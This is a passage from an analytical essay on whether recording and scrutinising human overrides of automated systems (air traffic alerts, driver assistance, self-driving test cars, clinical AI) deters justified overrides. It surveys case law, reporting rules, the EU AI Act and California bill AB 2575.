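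Neither American rule seems likely to deter pilots much. The law permits the departure from the clearance in advance, a short radio call takes little effort, and the pilot will probably die if the aircraft hits another one. Professional pilots in the simulator study on accountability also showed no significant change when experimenters held them accountable for their performance. But this is an inference from the rules and from a study of a different task. Neither IATA nor Blajev and Curtis asked pilots whether the prospect of a report had ever made them hesitate, and a count of the reports would miss pilots who hesitated and stayed on the clearance.

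### Controllers and automatic error detection

The FAA calls it an operational error when a controller's mistake brings two aircraft closer together than the required minimum distance. For years the centres that handle high-altitude traffic had software to detect these errors, while nearly 300 control towers and approach facilities relied on controllers to report their own. Controllers had a reason not to report them, because they could be taken off duty for days or weeks of retraining.

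The FAA then increased detection and reduced blame at about the same time. It installed automatic detection at the approach facilities, and in July 2008 it began introducing a confidential programme in which controllers could report errors and hazards without punishment. FAA (2009) told managers to keep errors out of employees' training records and to remove controllers from their posts only rarely during an investigation. The agency also stopped naming controllers in the error reports sent to headquarters. Its head described this change as "moving away from a culture of blame and punishment" in State Aviation Journal's *New FAA Safety Culture Reflected in Operational Error Reporting*.

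Reported errors rose by 53% in a year. The FAA credited better reporting, mostly through channels such as the confidential programme. In *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), auditors at the DOT Office of Inspector General were less sure, pointing out that errors had also risen by 39% at the high-altitude centres, where software had already been detecting them. Almost a quarter of the total increase came from 147 landings in Southern California that the FAA had reclassified as errors after withdrawing a waiver. The last two rows of the table are derived from the auditors' figures by subtraction.

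| | Year to September 2009 | Year to September 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported errors | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |
| High-altitude centres, with automatic detection throughout | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| Towers and approach facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| The same, without the reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |

Excluding the reclassified landings, errors rose almost as fast at facilities where detection was already automatic as at towers and approach facilities, where it was new or absent. If new detection and more honest reporting had caused most of the rise, errors should have risen much faster at the towers and approach facilities. The comparison is rough, because the confidential programme covered both kinds of facility and better replay tools made errors easier to confirm. But it gives little support to the view that the 53% rise mainly reflects more honest reporting.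 The most serious errors also rose, from 37 to 43 and then to 55 the year after.

The confidential reports are better evidence that protection leads people to report more. The facility's managers had no record of about half the events that controllers described in them. Some of these were hazards or near misses rather than errors, and nobody can say how many the controllers would have reported without protection. Still, an organisation that learns of twice as many events can correct more of them. *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, a statement from the controllers' union NATCA, says that no other safety programme had fixed more problems since 2008.

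Managers can also fear a record. In 2005 and 2008, investigators found that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth approach facility had deliberately classified controllers' errors as pilots' mistakes or as non-events to keep the facility's reported errors down. The FAA later moved investigations from individual facilities to three regional offices. Automatic detection still leaves room for human choice, since staff at those offices examined an alert only if the aircraft were separated by less than 70% of the required distance.

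These figures count the errors that were detected, but they don't show whether controllers worked differently once software began monitoring them. A nervous controller might leave larger gaps between aircraft than safety requires, which would reduce errors but delay flights. Researchers could check for this by using radar data to compare the average gap at the same facility, in similar traffic, before and after the monitoring began. That comparison would still measure caution in general rather than willingness to override a computer. The FAA's counts of operational errors, which are failures to keep aircraft far enough apart, don't record whether the controller had followed or rejected a computer's advice.

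## Drivers and test operators who take over from automated driving

Modern cars store some of the same information as airliners, but most motorists have no employer who examines it after an ordinary trip. A private driver who brakes, steers or accelerates against an assistance system mainly has to worry about the police, an insurer or a lawyer examining the data after a crash. By contrast, companies pay test operators to sit behind the wheel of a self-driving prototype and take over when it goes wrong, and engineers study the takeovers afterwards. For more than a decade, California also made companies report these takeovers to the state, which published the figures.

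### What the car stores

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when the car detects a crash. In the United States, these recorders must save the car's speed, how far the driver was pressing the accelerator and whether the driver was braking during the five seconds before impact. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, decided in 2024 to extend this to 20 seconds. The recorder doesn't have to store whether an assistance system was on. It normally saves nothing when a driver overrides the system in time to avoid a crash, so investigators who rely on these recorders mostly see takeovers that came too late or didn't work.

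UN Regulation 157 requires a second kind of recorder, a data storage system for automated driving, in cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. It works whether or not there is a crash, and stores the date and time whenever the automation switches on or off or asks the driver to take over. If the driver ended the automated driving, the entry also shows whether they used the off switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator. The system has room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

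This is an override log, since it requires nothing from the driver and includes no reasons. It is fairly balanced, because it also records when the driver ignores a request to take over and the car begins an emergency stop. But if the automation makes a mistake it doesn't detect and the driver does nothing, there may be no entry unless the car hits something.

Access to the recorded data depends on the country. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the event recorder's data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs consent or a court's authorisation, with a few exceptions, such as federal safety investigations. The act doesn't cover the additional data that some manufacturers collect from their cars over the mobile network. Such data became important evidence in a trial over Tesla's Autopilot. Regulation 157 leaves access to national law.

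### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (Claims Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

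McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed and braking but left the automatic steering on. Tesla used the pedal data to argue that McGee alone was at fault, because he was speeding, had overridden the system and wasn't watching the road. The plaintiffs used data from the same car to argue that Autopilot was still engaged and had detected obstacles ahead without warning him. Tesla had long said it didn't have some of this data. After an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, Tesla said it had found its own copy.

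The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* describes a 2016 Tesla video that the judge discussed before trial. In the video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. Tesla's share came to $43 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, with the case still pending, business groups asked the appeal court to throw out the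 award. One of their objections, summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), is that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

McGee's override was unjustified and made things worse. He hadn't concluded that the software was wrong, and no information available to him supported driving at 62 mph without looking at the road. The case therefore can't show that courts punish justified overrides, and the pedal data would have looked very different if he had been braking for the SUV. The case does show how a manufacturer can use the record of an override to blame the driver, as the idea of the moral crumple zone would predict, although the jury also blamed the manufacturer.

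A driver who takes over just before impact might still worry that the record will make the crash look like ordinary human error. In 16 crashes where Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles or other roadside obstacles, NHTSA found that Autopilot had disengaged less than a second before impact on average. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers any crash in which the automation was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, so a crash still counts in the federal figures as involving automation even if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. Taking over that late might still complicate a lawsuit.

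### Whether recorded drivers drive differently

Several studies have found that drivers have fewer accidents when they know they are being recorded. Wouters and Bos reported in 2000 on a trial with 840 Belgian and Dutch fleet vehicles, about a third of which had data recorders. They estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%.

A later American study helps to separate the effect of recording drivers from the effect of using the recordings. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski fitted lorries at two companies with cameras that saved video after sudden movements such as hard braking. For the first four weeks, the cameras recorded but managers could not see the videos. For the next 13 weeks, managers used the videos to coach drivers, and a light on the device came on when it had saved one. Risky events per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The cameras were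 there throughout, so the fall came from the feedback or from something else that changed at about the same time. The study had no comparison group of drivers without feedback.

Financial incentives may have a similar effect. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American insurer that offered new customers a discount if they let it temporarily monitor their driving. Judging by their claims, drivers became about 30% safer while they were monitored.

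None of the three studies measured takeovers from automated driving. They make it likely that drivers respond to a record when a manager or insurer acts on it, but a driver who responds by being more careful might override a faulty system sooner. Drivers could also become more hesitant to override. Insurers commonly treat hard braking as a sign of risky driving. If an assistance system fails to detect a stopped lorry, the driver has to brake hard, and the insurer's software may lower the driver's score as it would for someone who braked hard after following too closely. A crash count would not show how often drivers hesitated for this reason.

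Private drivers' accounts of their takeovers show little sign of such hesitation. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla owners, found that drivers switched off Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving Beta when they expected it to fail, when it behaved erratically, or when they thought the road or weather was unsuitable. Some did so because a passenger was uncomfortable or other motorists were getting angry. Having an audience therefore led some drivers to override more, as it did for Almog's freelancers. The researchers recruited owners through online forums and social media, so the participants were probably keener users than most. Their accounts also don't establish which takeovers were justified.

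### California's count of takeovers

California's rules for test operators created a much more direct reason to worry about the number of takeovers. From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report their "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as times when the automation switched off because of a detected failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies also had to report the miles driven, the circumstances of each disengagement, and whether the car or a person started it.

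Journalists and investors ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. Suppose a company drives 10,000 miles with 20 takeovers, or one every 500 miles. If it tells its operators to wait a little longer before stepping in, and they take over only 10 times, the figure doubles to 1,000 miles although the software is no better. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that using such figures to measure progress could encourage operators to take over less readily, which would make testing more dangerous. Companies could also improve their figures without making operators less willing to take over, by choosing easier roads or classifying fewer takeovers as necessary for safety.

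Companies objected to the figures too. Kyle Vogt, then a senior executive at the self-driving company Cruise, argued in 2020 that disengagements were a poor guide to whether a car was ready for the public. Google had said in its first report that it wasn't trying to minimise disengagements and that its operators took over cautiously. It replayed takeovers in a simulator to see what would have happened without them. The simulator predicted that the car would have hit something in 13 of the 69 cases where Google reported that a takeover was necessary for safety.

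This is one of the few attempts by a company to check its takeovers individually, but the company judged them by their predicted outcomes. The other 56 takeovers could all have been justified, since an operator who sees a car drifting towards a cyclist has to act without knowing what a simulation would predict.

The DMV agreed that the reports were a poor basis for ranking companies, describing them in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (California DMV, 2026) as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Others wanted to keep the reports because they were among the few public sources on how the cars performed. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, argued in 2018 that these reports and crash reports let ordinary people see how far the technology had come.

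In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that replaced the disengagement reports. The table lists the main changes, based on the old regulation and the DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that companies report | Those that safe operation required, and those after a detected failure | Those in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably |
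| How often | Once a year | Every month |
| Whether the car or a person started it | Reported | Not in the list of required details |
| Hard braking by the automation | Not reported separately | Reported above a set force, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |

The new reporting duties began in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. Companies must report a malfunction even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

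In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that companies had asked for a measure that left out routine takeovers. The DMV also writes that the old rule covered every deactivation, including precautionary ones. The regulation's wording is narrower than that, so companies may have read it differently from one another, which suggests another reason not to compare them.

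The new rules weaken the incentive that Koopman described. An operator who takes over because children are leaving a school ahead, while the system is working normally, adds nothing to the company's count. But companies still have to decide what counts as a malfunction, and they might differ on whether to report a takeover when the software works as designed but misjudges a gap in traffic. The count of hard braking gives operators a reason to take over, because braking early can prevent the automation from braking hard. No one has published a comparison of operators' behaviour under the two sets of rules.

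### What test operators say

The best evidence on how operators respond to their employers comes from China, where the California reports did not apply. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 operators from eight companies. The cars recorded the operators' takeovers so that engineers could analyse the faults.

Some companies asked operators to hold back. One operator's employer wanted staff to take over less readily, because once a person corrects the car, the company can't see what it would have done next. Another operator's manager told staff to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. When there was no emergency, most operators followed their company's policy. This supports the deterrence argument's fourth premise, that people adjust their overrides to what others want. But the first employer seems to have wanted better data, and the interviews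 don't show that operators held back because they feared having their takeovers recorded.

In an emergency, the interviewees paid little attention to the policy. One said he couldn't think about the company's requirements when he felt danger. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct. Some of those takeovers could therefore be mistakes, but the interviews can't establish how many.

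One operator explained that if he took over before an accident, he might be responsible for it, and if he didn't, he had failed to do his job. Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if the automation was running without human interference. In the threshold model, this policy raises the blame for overriding and lowers the blame for doing nothing, which creates a very strong incentive not to take over. Operators still said they would take over, even when it was too late to help. One doubted that the company would keep its promise, and another said he didn't know what his colleagues would do.

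People may overstate their courage, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that operators might not have wanted to admit neglecting their duties. But the operators had an obvious reason to act as they said they did, because they were in the car and could have been hurt in a crash.

Some test programmes also ask for an explanation, but only once the car is under control. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes a form that appears on a tablet after a disengagement. The possible causes include "Safety Issue", which opens further fields for an explanation, and "Intended and Safe", for takeovers not caused by a problem with the car's behaviour. Unlike the nearly hard stop at Penn, the form can't delay the takeover. A tired operator might choose the shorter answer to avoid the extra fields, which would make the data worse but wouldn't make the driving more dangerous.

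### The operator in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash using the car's data and video from a camera facing the driver's seat. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her. Vasquez had been looking down and looked back at the road about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked less than a second after it.

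The NTSB concluded that Vasquez had failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to a television programme on it and had looked down at work messages on another device. The NTSB also criticised Uber. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and managers could watch recordings of the operators but rarely did.

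That camera is an example of a record that failed to change behaviour because nobody acted on it. If managers had regularly checked the recordings, they might have noticed operators' habit of looking down and warned them about it. The warnings would have encouraged justified takeovers, because an operator has to be watching the road to make one.

In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and received three years' supervised probation. She was punished for not taking over in time. An operator who follows the news would learn from this that doing nothing can lead to punishment. In the threshold model, that raises the blame for wrongly following the system and makes overriding more attractive.

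Uber had a reason to want fewer takeovers. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that the company was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. But nothing in the NTSB's reconstruction suggests that Vasquez saw Herzberg in time and held back because of the target.

### How much time there is to be deterred

The Uber car was travelling at 39 mph, or about 17 metres per second, when it hit Herzberg. An operator who sees a pedestrian 17 metres ahead at that speed has no time to consider how a takeover would look in a report. Dixit, Chand and Nair found that operators took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control, based on the companies' own figures in early Californian disengagement reports. A loan officer has minutes or days to think about what a manager might say, and a doctor dismissing an alert usually has several seconds.

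The driver's own safety is also at risk, and the threshold model predicts that recording will do little to deter someone who cares that much about the outcome. This makes it easier to believe the Chinese operators' claim that they forget company policy in an emergency.

Deterrence can still affect how an operator responds to an emergency by shaping habits beforehand. Over many trips, an operator develops a habit of stepping in early or late, and managers can influence that habit through training and targets. If they teach an operator to wait one more second before taking over, the operator will react a second later when a pedestrian appears, even without thinking about the managers. The same could happen to a private driver who has learned to brake gently to keep an insurance discount.

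Many takeovers also aren't sudden. A driver who notices the car wandering slightly in heavy rain can take over now or wait for the next exit, and has plenty of time to consider that the takeover will be recorded. Counting only emergency takeovers would miss these decisions, while counting all takeovers would mix them with routine ones, such as those for parking or lane changes. Researchers could learn more by measuring how close the car was to a hazard when the person took over. If companies began counting takeovers and operators then let the car get closer to hazards before stepping in, on the same roads and with the same software, that would be good evidence of deterrence, even if the number of takeovers stayed the same.

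## What laws on human oversight of AI require and protect

Laws on AI increasingly require that a person be able to overrule the software, and some require the software to keep records. They seldom limit what an employer may do with the record of an override, or address whether the record discourages people from overriding. Legal protection could matter most to people such as loan officers and nurses, who have time to think about the consequences of an override.

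### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that rates people's creditworthiness, screens job applicants or helps public authorities decide who gets benefits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. This should help people who would otherwise miss an error, but it does little for those who see the error and fear a manager's reaction.

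Article 26 requires deployers, the act's term for organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lawyer could argue that a bank that reprimands a loan officer for every override hasn't given her the necessary authority, but the duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to decide. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

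Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For most systems, it doesn't specifically require a record of what the human did. A developer could probably comply by storing inputs, outputs and faults, without recording whether a loan officer agreed with the system.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Deployers may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the log must identify who checked it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. When police use such a system to search recorded footage, they must also document each use in the case file.

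If police arrest the wrong person, as they did in Detroit, an investigator can use this record to find out who confirmed the software's match. In the threshold model, that raises the blame for wrongly following the system, so it should make people more willing to reject a doubtful match. It could also make them reject some correct matches.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. There is therefore no evidence yet of how they affect overrides.

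A bank could satisfy all three articles and still require loan officers to give a written reason only when they reject the software's advice. The act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but it has no equivalent rule for people who override the system.

### Telling real review from rubber-stamping

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The rule doesn't apply if a person makes the decision, so organisations are tempted to appoint someone who approves whatever the computer proposes. A record of overrides helps regulators check whether that person ever disagrees with the computer.

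The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far operators rely on automated outputs. It gives the example of VioGén, a tool Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that such a high figure may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement.

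Like any override rate, the figure can't settle that question. An auditor would have to read individual cases, including ones where the officer agreed.

Audits of this kind could offset the deterrent effect of recording, because an organisation needs some overrides to show the regulator that its review is real. But managers could also set an informal quota. If staff had to override the system in one case in twenty, the statistics would look convincing, but some of the people in those cases would be harmed.

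The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes the test whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, first published before that change, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO recommends analysing how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject that output. The Home Office's IPIC tool prompts officials to explain only rejections, so it does not collect their reasons for accepting its output.

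In its guidance on meaningful human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority stresses that time pressure and a confusing interface can affect a reviewer's decision, even if the reviewer has the formal power to change the result.

Of these regulators, the EDPS gives the clearest warning about deterrence. It writes that operators may not override a system "due to fear of potential consequences", particularly if the recommendation might later prove correct. It adds that they can exercise their authority only if they don't fear open or unspoken consequences from their employer. However, the case it uses as an illustration involved a lack of authority rather than fear of using it. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisers had no power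 to change how it used the algorithm.

According to the EDPS, some local managers at Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to the program's results because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A record of overrides can therefore discourage overrides if it worries managers, even when counsellors aren't worried about it.

Despite its warning, the EDPS mentions without criticism that operators may have to explain why they rejected an output. It doesn't suggest asking them to explain acceptances too. It does mention an alternative, having operators enter their own decision before they see the system's. This takes the same effort whether they agree or disagree with the system, but it is practical only when there is enough time. The EDPS paper offers no legal interpretation, so an employer would not break the law just by ignoring this advice.

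### California's bill to protect overrides

In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill that directly addresses punishment for overriding AI. Assembly member Liz Ortega introduced it after health care workers told her that their managers expected them to follow AI output. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Ortega describes a "double bind" in which workers risk blame if they follow a wrong recommendation and retaliation if they override it.

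The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on overriding or relying on an AI system's output. It covered workers who provided direct patient care and used professional judgement within the limits of their role. They would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's procedures, except any that required them to accept the AI's output.

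AB 2575 would also have barred AI developers, and hospitals that choose or use AI systems, from arguing in a lawsuit that a worker's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause of the harm. A superseding cause is a later event that legally breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, and proving one can sometimes free the defendant from liability. Developers and hospitals could still have argued that the worker shared the blame. The rule would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians, who would have remained liable for careless treatment under the ordinary rules.

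The two parts of the bill could have had opposite effects on overrides. Suppose a worker faces 20 units of blame for a wrong override, half of it from the employer, and 10 units for wrongly following the AI, and that overriding takes 1 unit of effort. A worker who considers only blame and effort then overrides when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds 0.70. If the law removes the employer's half of the blame for overriding, the threshold falls to 0.55. If the rule on lawsuits also halves the blame for wrongly following the AI, the threshold rises to 0.73, slightly above the original 0.70. The rule's effect would probably have been smaller, since defendants could still have blamed the worker in part. But a law that protects people from blame for failing to override can weaken their incentive to override, even if it is fairer to them.

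### What the nurses and the hospitals argued

The California Nurses Association, a union, co-sponsored the bill. Its president, Sandy Reding, argued that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* adds that the bill would prevent companies from scapegoating workers who used their tools. The union's lobbyist, Carmen Comsti, pointed out that nurses have a professional duty to speak up when they think something will harm a patient. A nurse who follows a wrong recommendation to avoid trouble therefore fails in that duty.

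Hospitals, physicians' groups and health insurers opposed the bill. In a letter to state senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), they claimed the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override AI without review or supervision. They also feared that a hospital could be held liable for responding to a mistaken override with discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine a clinician's decisions.

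These fears had some basis in an earlier draft. In April, a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, worried that the ban on retaliation might shield workers from any professional accountability. Legislators then added the duty to meet the standard of care, and later the duty to follow an employer's procedures. After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* still described the bill as prohibiting action against a worker even if the override had harmed a patient. That description omits the bill's word "solely", which would have allowed a hospital to discipline a nurse for careless treatment as long as the override itself wasn't the only reason.

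Separating the two would be difficult in practice. Suppose an AI system warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a nurse dismisses the warning without examining the patient. The hospital could say it disciplined her for skipping the examination. Now suppose she examined the patient, found nothing wrong and recorded normal readings, but the patient became much worse overnight. Her override may have been justified, and the bill was meant to protect her. The hospital might still say her examination was inadequate, and someone would have to decide whether it was.

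The bill would have sent complaints to California's Labor Commissioner, whose office enforces employment law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, Newsom objected that the commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. Newsom didn't discuss the rule on lawsuits in his veto message.

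Legislators had tried to avoid this problem. The final text required the commissioner to decide whether the employer had retaliated, but not to make a final ruling on whether the worker had met the standard of care. But the commissioner could hardly judge the hospital's explanation in the second sepsis case without forming some view of the nurse's examination. Newsom's objection about who should decide is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving the nurse unprotected. A later bill could have an independent clinician advise the commissioner.

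Neither the union's statement nor the hospitals' letter gives a count of workers punished for overriding AI. An emergency physician at Kaiser Permanente told Capitol Weekly that they often wanted to delete much of what an AI tool suggested, so some clinicians readily disagree with the software. A nurse with less independence may be less ready to disagree. No one knows how many justified overrides the bill would have encouraged.

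AB 2575 also placed no limits on recording overrides. A hospital could have logged every override, required a written explanation for each and counted them by nurse, as long as it didn't retaliate. The protection could have reassured only workers who knew about it, but legislators also weakened the bill's requirements to inform them. An earlier draft required a notice telling workers that they could override the AI when necessary to meet the standard of care. The June version, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), dropped this notice, and the final version dropped the remaining duties to give staff information about the software.

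### What California enacted instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which the nurses' union had also sponsored. It requires hospitals and other providers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still use independent judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. The table compares the final texts of the vetoed bill and AB 1979. The text of AB 1979 is in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

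| | AB 2575 (vetoed) | AB 1979 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional judgement | Declared workers' freedom to use it to be state policy | Providers must take reasonable steps to preserve it |
| Employer punishes a worker solely for overriding or relying on AI | Prohibited | Not addressed |
| Developer or hospital blames a worker's failure to override | Could not call it a superseding cause | Not addressed |
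| AI independently performs work that requires a licence | Not addressed | Prohibited |
| Enforcement | Workers could complain to the Labor Commissioner | Medical boards can act against physicians, and licensing boards can seek court orders against unlicensed practice |
| Records of overrides | Not addressed | Not addressed |

AB 1979 was much less controversial. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the board as neutral, and the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) records that the hospitals became neutral after amendments. One reason may be that the law doesn't define "reasonable steps". A hospital could make overriding slow and awkward and still argue that its nurses were able to do it. A nurse could reply that this ability is of little use if she risks her job by using it, and that reasonable steps should include protection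 from punishment. Regulators or courts will have to decide which reading is right.

A second law signed that day, SB 947, may help some people whose employers count their overrides. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), it bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data. If software flagged a nurse for overriding more alerts than her colleagues, her hospital presumably couldn't fire her on that basis alone, but it could still fire her after a manager reviewed the case. The manager would need to read the patients' records to find out whether her overrides were justified, and the federation's summary doesn't indicate that the law requires this.

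*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pushed for, and that the two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. California law already prohibits health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about unsafe care. A nurse who reports that an alert system is unreliable therefore has clearer protection than one who overrides an alert without reporting a problem.

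### A European law that protects overseers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, is closer to what the Californian nurses wanted, but it covers companies that use apps to organise work such as food delivery and taxi rides. Their software may assign jobs, rate workers or suspend accounts. The companies must employ enough people to oversee it, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They must also be protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job.

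The protection is broad because it covers everything overseers do in that role, including accepting a decision after checking it. It should reduce the blame overseers get from their employer for wrongly overriding a decision or wrongly accepting one, which would leave them freer to consider what is right for the delivery rider. The employer also has an obvious defence if an overseer never looks at the cases, because that person isn't doing the job. But courts would still have to distinguish an honest misjudgement from neglect, as the Labor Commissioner would have had to do in California.

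EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to know whether overseers will feel safer. The directive covers only people who oversee software that manages platform workers, and does not protect, for example, loan officers or job centre counsellors.

### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green's more basic objection is that these laws depend on abilities that people mostly don't have. He argues this of all 41 policies he examined on human oversight of algorithms in government. Some prohibit decisions without a human, others stress that officials are free to disagree with the software, and others try to make the human's role meaningful, for instance through training or explanations. But according to his review of research on how people use algorithms' advice, officials defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and do little better when the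 advice is explained.

Green argues that such policies can do harm. A legislature that would have rejected an unreliable algorithm may accept it because a human will check the results. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. Green would therefore require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

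One reply to Green's objection is that some people oversee algorithms well. Allegheny County's call screeners often did so when they could check a faulty score against the original records, but most bail judges did worse than the algorithm. The objection is therefore strongest where the overseer has little useful information that the software lacks, and weaker where the overseer can examine the patient or see the road.

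Officials who could catch a system's errors sometimes fail to do so because of what their employer wants. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor writes that staff had the power and understanding to override the automated results, but management put the number of notices ahead of accuracy. Better training would have done little to change those priorities.

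A European Commission experiment, which the EDPS also describes, tested 1,400 professionals on recruitment and lending decisions, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and another that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, which supports Green. But they also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests openly. Some of them may have recognised an unfair recommendation and seen no reason to reject it.

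The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing oversight institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased. Organisations would have to justify using an automated system, rotate the people who oversee it and involve several people in decisions. They would also publish the results when they test their oversight, and the people affected could challenge decisions in court. Laux doesn't think this would remove all the risk. Collective decisions could reduce the fear of being blamed alone, but could also encourage each person to leave the checking to someone else, as may have happened with Skitka's two-person crews.

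The EDPS partly agrees with Green. It wants public evaluation and approval before an agency introduces a controversial system, and it warns against using human oversight to excuse a defective one. But it also thinks oversight can help if overseers are able to intervene, have enough information and the authority to act, and intend to reduce harm.

Green is right to demand evidence, and an agency should account for deterrence when gathering it. Suppose a bank tests its loan officers in a training room and they catch 80 of 100 wrong recommendations. At work, the software records their names beside each override, and a manager asks about the monthly figures. If they catch only 60 of 100 there, the test measured their ability accurately but overstated the protection customers would get. A test of human oversight should therefore use the same recording rules, workload and managers as the job.

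## How to record overrides and test whether the record deters them

An organisation that stopped recording overrides for fear of deterring its staff would lose one of its best ways of finding faulty software. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined six months of alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Of about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted people's work, eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

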